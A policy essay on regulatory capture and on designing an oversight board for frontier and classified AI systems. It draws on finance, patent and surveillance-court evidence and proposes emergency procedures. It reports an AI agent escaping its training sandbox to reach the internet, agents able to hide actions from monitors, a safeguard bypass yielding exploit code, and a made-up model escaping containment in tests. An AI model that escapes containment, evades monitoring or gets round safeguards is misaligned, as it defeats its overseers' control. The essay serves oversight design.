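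The best-known channel of influence is the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. An examiner may go easy on a company she hopes to join, or on an agency or a White House that could give her a better post. A board also depends on developers and agencies for most of what it knows about a system. Whoever controls its budget can punish it, and a company can threaten it with lawsuits or political trouble.

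The channel that is hardest to detect is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*. Regulators who spend their days with an industry may come to see problems as it does without noticing the change. This is hard to distinguish from learning, and Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated the outlook for its own benefit. Another ProMarket article describes a possible sign of it at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). None of the enforcement lawyers identified there in 2015 left to represent shareholders suing companies, although SEC leaders have long called such lawsuits an essential supplement to their own work. But the lawyers may just have preferred the pay elsewhere.

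### When regulators hope for industry jobs

Economists have studied the revolving door more than the other channels because career moves are recorded. Companies might hire former officials for their contacts or to reward past favours, which would give serving officials a reason to be lenient. They might also hire them for their skill, which would give serving officials a reason to be strict, since hard cases let them demonstrate it.

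SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the agency seem to have been tougher enforcers than those who joined other law firms. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC defence work, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier cases and a somewhat greater chance that the lawyer had charged the chief executive. On some measures, though, lawyers who worked in Washington or later joined a firm with many SEC alumni had been more lenient. The study could not include cases that SEC lawyers dropped before filing, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

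*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 profiles of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. It found that more regulators left for private jobs in the states and years with the most severe enforcement, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency. But the study tracked total flows, and severe enforcement makes banks want anyone who knows the rules, including an examiner who had been lenient with one of them.

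*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that when financial firms hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015, their shares rose on the announcement by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry. Investors may have expected favours, but over the next quarter the firms also borrowed less and their share prices became steadier. The effect did not appear when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. The study found little evidence of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after a hire. Shive and Forster could count only published enforcement, so they concluded that any trading of favours was not flagrant.

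American patent examiners, by contrast, granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. An examiner who would normally grant 60 applications in 100 would therefore grant about 68 to 71 for a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* by linking more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so the favoured firms were not simply getting easier cases.

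The examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area, where they may have hoped to find work, and most generous in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that those inventions were weaker. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit bargain.

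Federal officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. The SEC was exempt from this rule until 2013. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that SEC lawyers above the threshold took more enforcement actions once the rule applied to them. This suggests that the prospect of outside jobs had discouraged them from enforcement.

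### Why the studies disagree

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and the wider evidence looks contradictory too. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, report that senior regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly than those who do not.

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared. Duchin, deHaan and their colleagues compared different officials, and ambitious officials may be both stricter and more employable. The patent researchers could compare an examiner's decisions about a future employer with the same examiner's other decisions. An official can be stricter than her colleagues overall but easier on the firms she hopes to join.

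The effect of the revolving door also depends on what the future employer wants. A law firm that fights the SEC wants skilled litigators, and an SEC lawyer who won large damages has shown that skill. A firm that files patents, by contrast, wants applications granted. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) therefore argues that restrictions should differ between agencies and between the jobs officials take afterwards.

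An AI developer looks more like the patent firms, because it would be both the applicant and a possible employer. The temptation to favour it would be much larger. Patent examiners favoured future employers even though they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years and could expect only $100,000 to $160,000 outside. An engineer on the ordinary civil service scale could earn five times as much at an AI company.

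Having few potential employers can push examiners towards leniency or strictness. An examiner who offended one of six large developers would lose a sixth of the best jobs, while a patent examiner has many firms to choose from. However, the other five developers might want to hire somebody who had found a serious flaw in a rival's model, if they heard about it. SEC lawyers built their reputations in public court cases, but few people could read an examiner's classified findings. Secrecy would therefore weaken the incentive to be strict but not the incentive to be lenient.

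### How stock exchanges policed themselves

Self-regulation brings the industry into the regulator from the start. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how it has changed over about 90 years in the American securities business. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. Their association was the predecessor of FINRA, the model for several of the 2026 AI plans.

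The exchanges used some of this freedom to help their members. The New York Stock Exchange fixed minimum commissions, so investors could not shop around for a cheaper broker. The SEC ended the practice in 1975, the same year Congress gave it much more power to review, change and add to the exchanges' rules.

The dealers' association had its own scandal in 1994. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. The gap between the buying and selling prices on these stocks therefore seldom fell below 25 cents, when competition could have cut it to 12.5. The extra eighth earned dealers $125 on every 1,000 shares they bought and resold.

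This case comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The price gap that competition would have produced gave a clear measure of the public interest, and the actual gap was wider. Investigators also obtained recordings of traders pressing one another to keep it wide. In 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had undue influence over the association meant to police them. The SEC required more diverse boards, with seats for the public (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

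Christie and Schultz based their discovery on price records that any researcher could obtain, but nobody outside the government could check an AI industry body's handling of a classified model in the same way. Reserving seats for public members may not be enough either. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which those members' own conflicts of interest gradually change a board's priorities.

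Thomas argues that an AI body would be easier to watch because it would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000 or more. The fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But Thomas acknowledges that each of a dozen AI developers would be far more powerful than an ordinary brokerage. Frazier would prefer several specialised private evaluators, each under the federal agency that knows its field, but accepts that developers might shop for the most lenient evaluator. Secret systems pose a further problem because the agency that knows the field may also be a customer of the developer.

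### The surveillance court

The studies of job moves reveal little about capture by security agencies. A better test is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which since 1978 has decided in secret whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. Its judges hold lifetime posts on other federal courts, so their careers don't depend on the FBI. But usually only the government's lawyers appear before them. From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

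Defenders of the court reply that it has most of its influence before it decides. Government lawyers must submit a draft at least seven days before they want a decision. The court questions the draft, and the lawyers then revise or withdraw what the judge will not accept. U.S. Department of Justice (2026) figures for 2025 show how much the method of counting matters.

| | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches |
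|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 0 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Share changed or denied | 3% | 39% |

The comparable share for proposals in 2024 was about a quarter. These figures show that the court is not a rubber stamp, although some of the changes are small. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order that shortens a wiretap or adds a reporting duty. The figures also miss some of the court's influence, because the Office leaves out cases in which the government merely added facts to its application after the court asked questions.

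But judges can correct only what they can see. They approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had given the agency information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email to hide this relationship and later pleaded guilty. The department has since conceded that the last two applications were invalid.

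Horowitz then checked whether the case was unusual. FBI agents must keep a file of documents that support each factual statement in an application. His auditors selected 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. The department later acknowledged 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four material. The Page applications were therefore much worse than most, but the judges had no way to distinguish them from the others.

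None of this proves capture in the strict sense. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the agents on the Page case had deliberately misled the court, though their explanations did not satisfy him. But the judges relied on the FBI for their facts despite having secure jobs, much as Britain's Judicial Commissioners relied on MI5.

### What outside advocates changed

Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers, and their arguments have helped change some of the rules. In 2018 the court reviewed how the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. The appointed lawyers argued that agents should have to write down their reasons for a search before reading the results. Judge James Boasberg agreed that the FBI's procedures were inadequate. An appeals court upheld part of his ruling in 2019, and the FBI began to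 require written reasons.

After the Page report, the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to examine the FBI's proposed reforms. He found them insufficient, and the court ordered further measures.

The court and its appeals court rarely appoint advocates. They made seven such appointments in 2024, when the government submitted 352 applications. Nobody argued against the Page wiretaps. In April 2024 Congress also told the court to appoint an advocate for its reviews of the Section 702 programme, unless the judge finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. But advocates mostly argue about legal questions, and a lawyer who sees only the government's application cannot spot what the FBI has left out of it.

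### Ranking the defences

**Outside audit** has the best record, because auditors compare what an agency told its overseer with the agency's own files. Horowitz's team found in a few months what the judges had missed for years. An AI board's auditor could do this by sampling. Suppose the board approves 40 systems in a year, and four of the applications leave out something serious. An auditor who checks 10 at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four, and one who checks 20 has a 95% chance. Agencies should not know in advance which files the auditor will choose.

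**Independent payment** matters nearly as much, since auditors can be captured too. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

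The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much the payment contributed by itself. It still gives reason to worry about the White House accord, under which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. Mixed funding from industry and government would probably help if neither could pick the examiner or withhold payment, but no comparable experiment has tested mixed funding.

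**Appointed opponents** have changed the surveillance court's rules, but there is less evidence that they improve individual decisions. For AI, the opponent should be a technical team with its own access to the model and logs, so that it can try to prove the application wrong. When the board leans towards refusal, the team should argue for approval, because a president might want the board to block a disfavoured company's safe model. The team should not depend on the board for its next contract.

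**Rotating examiners** makes leniency visible. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of a talk by Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study of bank regulators' careers. Seru and his colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The rotation exposed this difference, which nobody could have measured if each bank had always had the same examiner, but it did not make state examiners stricter. An AI board could replace two of the three engineers on a system's team each year and keep the third for continuity. It would also limit how long resident inspectors stay at one site.

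The evidence for **protected dissent** comes mostly from individual cases. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Staff told him that they deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner who said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. An AI examiner should be able to attach a signed objection to a finding and send it to the congressional committees without her managers' permission. This would be easy to set up, but it doesn't help when examiners share the same outlook and none of them objects.

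**Cooling-off periods** are popular, but officials get around them. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the pay records of 22 million federal employees and found that in 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the level that triggers the one-year ban. They estimate that 49% of regulators in those agencies gave up about $6,400 in pay to avoid the ban. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among congressional staff. Kalmenovitz and colleagues calculated that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by only another 0.5%.

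An AI law could close that loophole by covering every examiner, whatever her salary. But the industry has few employers. If 16 engineers examined 40 systems a year in teams of three, each would take part in seven or eight examinations. A rule against joining any developer whose model she had examined could shut an examiner out of most of the industry within a year or two. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that such restrictions can discourage talented people from joining an agency at all.

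The board could pay departing engineers during the ban. With 20 engineers who stay four years on average, five would leave each year. Paying each of them $1 million for a year would cost $5 million, or 11% of the $45 million budget estimated earlier. That is expensive for a defence backed by such modest evidence, so a six-month paid ban on joining developers would be a reasonable start.

| Rank | Defence | Captor it restrains most | How someone could defeat it |
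|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside audit of the original records | Security agencies | Keep poor records, or dismiss the auditor |
| 2 | Independent payment and assignment | Developers | Cut the central fund |
| 3 | Appointed opponents | Security agencies and developers | Appoint them rarely, or show them only the application |
| 4 | Rotated examiners | Developers | Leave too few examiners to rotate |
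| 5 | Protected dissent | All three, if somebody objects | Hire people who already agree |
| 6 | Cooling-off periods | Developers | Take a job just outside the ban |

The party in power is the hardest of the three to restrain, because a president can dismiss the people who run most of these defences. Horowitz worked inside the department he criticised, and President Trump's dismissal of other inspectors general in 2025 showed how vulnerable such officials are to removal. The AI board's auditor should therefore work for Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, and the board's statute should give the auditor a right of access. A president could still order agencies to shut the auditor out, but he would be defying a law, and Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, would know.

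## Acting fast enough: emergencies and a worked example

Outside audits and appointed opponents would make a board's decisions more reliable, but they take time. A board may have only days to judge a system an agency urgently needs, and hours to restrict one that has begun to misbehave.

### The calendar problem

The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates holds eight scheduled meetings a year, or one about every 46 days. The June 2026 executive order gives officials at most 30 days with a new model before its developer shares it with trusted partners. Suppose an AI board kept the Fed's calendar and a window opened on a random day. The chance that it would close before the next meeting is:

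(46 − 30)/46 ≈ 35%

Many of the other meetings would come before there were any results to discuss. If the tests, the staff report and the agency's reply take 22 days, only a meeting in the last eight days would be useful, and the chance of one is 8/46, or about 17%. To ensure that a meeting always fell within those eight days, the board would have to meet roughly once a week.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed cut interest rates twice without waiting for a scheduled meeting. An AI board could likewise meet whenever a case was ready, so scheduling is the easiest part of the problem to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI ran into harder parts of the problem in 2026.

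### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

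Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Within about 24 hours, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

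Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover a model that runs on American servers, since the user receives only its answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

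The dispute ended before a court could settle the question. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

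The order may have been unnecessary. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's.

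A board would have been no faster at imposing the restriction, which took about a day, but it could have shortened the 18 days that followed. Its engineers could have run Amazon's prompts on other models during the first weekend and told officials whether Fable 5 added anything beyond what those models could do. The board could also have proposed a narrower remedy, such as sending all hacking-related requests to a weaker model until Anthropic had a fix, and stated in advance the conditions for ending the restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the order was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold, so Anthropic had no fixed standard to meet.

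Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers proportionate to the problem. He expects critics to say that industry or the party in power would control it, and answers that in June, one company's unverified claims about another were enough to cause a shutdown. That is a good reason to have somebody check such claims, but it doesn't show that an agency whose leaders the president could replace would have been fair to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military use.

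A board for secret systems would have had its best opportunity before 9 June, while both models were still company-confidential. But it might also have missed the bypass, since outsiders found a way past these safeguards even though Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

### OpenAI's September pause

On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI research agent reached the public internet from a training environment that should have kept it offline. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

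OpenAI's procedures, announced in August, already required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By that standard, the run should have ended about 42 minutes after the agent's first query, but it lasted about 162 minutes.

Five days later, the public learned of the incident and of a wider pause in training. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company barred internet access during training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training restarted on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier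 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI later described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers the company's research computers and also stops the models if it breaks down, which is a sensible way to fail. But the 35 seconds do not include the time staff spend working out whether an alert is real, and a faster switch cannot shorten that time.

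No outside board could have stopped the agent within minutes. The operator has to do that, but a board can check beforehand that the operator can. The board's resident inspectors could set off a test alert without warning, perhaps on a Sunday, and time the response. A few such drills in August might have exposed the broken automatic stop.

The board could have contributed more to the decision to restart. OpenAI set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had been met. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. The board could have read that documentation and checked the repairs before training resumed three days later.

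Somebody needs to make such checks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, Reuters reported.

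Members of Congress have concentrated on the power to shut models down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. One official can act faster than a committee, but if the system belonged to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, the secretary would be shutting down a colleague's programme, and both work for the president. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the shutdown with the companies, which would not help if the dangerous copy were running on a government network.

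### How insulated bodies act in a hurry

The Fed can lend to firms other than ordinary banks only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and at least five of its seven governors must agree. Since 2010 the Treasury Secretary has also had to approve each lending programme in advance. Each programme must be open to a broad group of borrowers, so the Fed cannot design one to rescue a single firm. The Fed must also report to Congress within seven days of authorising help.

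A high voting threshold is risky if members are hard to reach. On 11 September 2001, only one Federal Reserve governor was in Washington. The next year, Congress allowed the available governors to approve emergency lending by unanimous vote if there are at least two of them and they cannot reach the others in time. The Fed used this rule in March 2008 to support the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. The Fed had only five governors then, one was travelling, and the other four approved the loan.

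In an emergency at a particular plant, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission alone holds the commission's powers and must report to the other members afterwards. A reorganisation in 1980 introduced this rule after the Three Mile Island accident the year before, when the commissioners had to discuss whether to recommend an evacuation while they knew little about the state of the reactor. The arrangement depends on what counts as an emergency. In 2011 the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, used the powers after the Fukushima disaster, and colleagues questioned whether the law covered an accident at a foreign plant.

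Other emergency orders expire automatically. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a share for ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing a new order whenever the last one expired. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The agency also keeps one commissioner on duty for urgent business between meetings.

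These bodies require more agreement for decisions that are harder to undo. An emergency loan may put billions of dollars at risk for years, while a trading suspension ends within days. An AI board could do the same, as in the illustrative rules below.

| Time available | Who acts | What they may do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The operator's automatic system or its staff | Stop a model when it meets a trigger the board has approved | When staff show that the alarm was false, or the duty member agrees to a restart |
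| Hours | The board's duty member | Restrict a system in use | After 72 hours, unless three members confirm the order |
| Days | Three members, on a secure line | Extend the restriction once | After 14 days, unless the full board votes to keep it |
| Weeks | The full board | Approve, refuse or set conditions | On the date the board sets |

The law should forbid a fresh 72-hour order on the same facts. Otherwise, a duty member could keep issuing new ones, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did. The duty member would also have to stay near a secure room, because classified evidence can't be discussed over an ordinary telephone. The roster has to cover weekends, since Lutnick sent his letter on a Friday afternoon and OpenAI's agent got online on a Sunday.

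Treasury approval suits emergency lending because taxpayers may bear the losses. A similar rule for AI restrictions would be a mistake if it let the agency running the system veto them. Such a rule would suit emergencies in which an agency urgently needs a model that the board has not yet approved. The agency head could start using the model at once and accept responsibility in writing. The board would then have three working days to confirm or end the permission, the same time British judges have to review urgent warrants. The exception should not cover a model that has already failed a test, because the president can openly override the board to use one.

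Thomas argues that a supervised industry body could act faster than a government agency, but he is mainly referring to writing rules. If a developer contested a finding, his process would require an attempt to settle before any appeal. An emergency order would have to take effect while the talks and appeals continued.

### Thirty days with one classified model

In this invented example, a military agency wants to start using a classified model, Lantern, on day 30 to find and repair weaknesses in the agency's own networks. Congress requires advance approval for systems that might leave their assigned computers. The board has five members and a quorum of three, and an approval needs three votes.

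In the first run, everything works. In the second, the only engineer qualified to run the containment tests gets her clearance two weeks late, and one of the five board members has resigned.

| Step | What happens | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency files its application | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Access | Engineers get the model, its logs and places on the compartment's access list | Day 3 | Day 3, but day 17 for the containment specialist |
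| Tests | The team runs 60 containment trials with an internet connection and 60 without | Days 4 to 17 | Days 18 to 31 |
| Staff report | The findings go to the members and the agency | Day 19 | Day 33 |
| Reply | The agency answers in writing | Day 22 | Day 36 |
| Vote | Members sign their findings and then vote | Day 24 | Day 38 |
| Possible override | The president may set a refusal aside | Day 25 | Day 39 |
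| Public notice | The board publishes the fact and date of any override | Day 30 | Day 44 |

In the first run, Lantern escapes in 2 of the 60 trials with an internet connection and in none of the trials without one. The agency replies that its monitoring would have caught both escapes. The board votes four to one to refuse the connected version and approve the offline one for 90 days.

The board's approval is short-term because the evidence is limited. By the rule used earlier for a tolerated probability of harm, n ≈ 3/p, 60 clean trials rule out only escape rates above about 5%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 clean trials, which the team could not finish in two weeks. The agency can run the remaining trials while it uses the offline version, and the board can review the results before renewing its approval.

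The president decides that the agency needs the connected version and signs an override on day 25. The congressional committees receive the order and the board's reply by day 27. On day 30 the public learns that an override has taken place, but not the system's name. The order lapses on day 85 unless both houses of Congress vote to extend it.

Even this run strains the staff. The earlier budget allowed 18 engineer-weeks for an examination, so finishing one in two weeks takes nine engineers. Two urgent cases at once would take 18, but the budget pays for only 16 besides the resident inspectors. The board would have to borrow residents or decide which case could wait.

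In the second run, the access rule fails first, on day 3. The other engineers can measure Lantern's hacking skill, but nobody can answer the question that approval depends on. The decision deadline fails on day 30, when the tests are still under way. The board keeps its quorum throughout, and on day 38 the four remaining members approve the offline version by three votes to one. The dissenter could have blocked it if one more member had been absent.

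A 90-day limit on access decisions may be reasonable for a new member's first clearance, but it is too long for a 30-day case. The board needs people who hold clearances before any application arrives, including at least two qualified for each essential test. Adding a cleared engineer to a compartment's list should then take no more than two days.

The law must also settle what happens if the board has not voted by day 30. If silence counted as approval, an agency could get Lantern approved by delaying one engineer's clearance. If it counted as refusal, the board could block a system by doing nothing. A better rule would start the clock only when the agency has provided full access. An agency that withheld a clearance would then delay its own start date, and the board would still face a deadline once it had full access.

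That rule would be unfair to a private developer waiting to release a model, because the government controls the clearances and its delays would hold up the release. For company-confidential systems, the 30-day period should pause only when the developer withholds something. If officials cause the delay, the period should still end on schedule, and the board should tell Congress which tests it could not complete and who was responsible.
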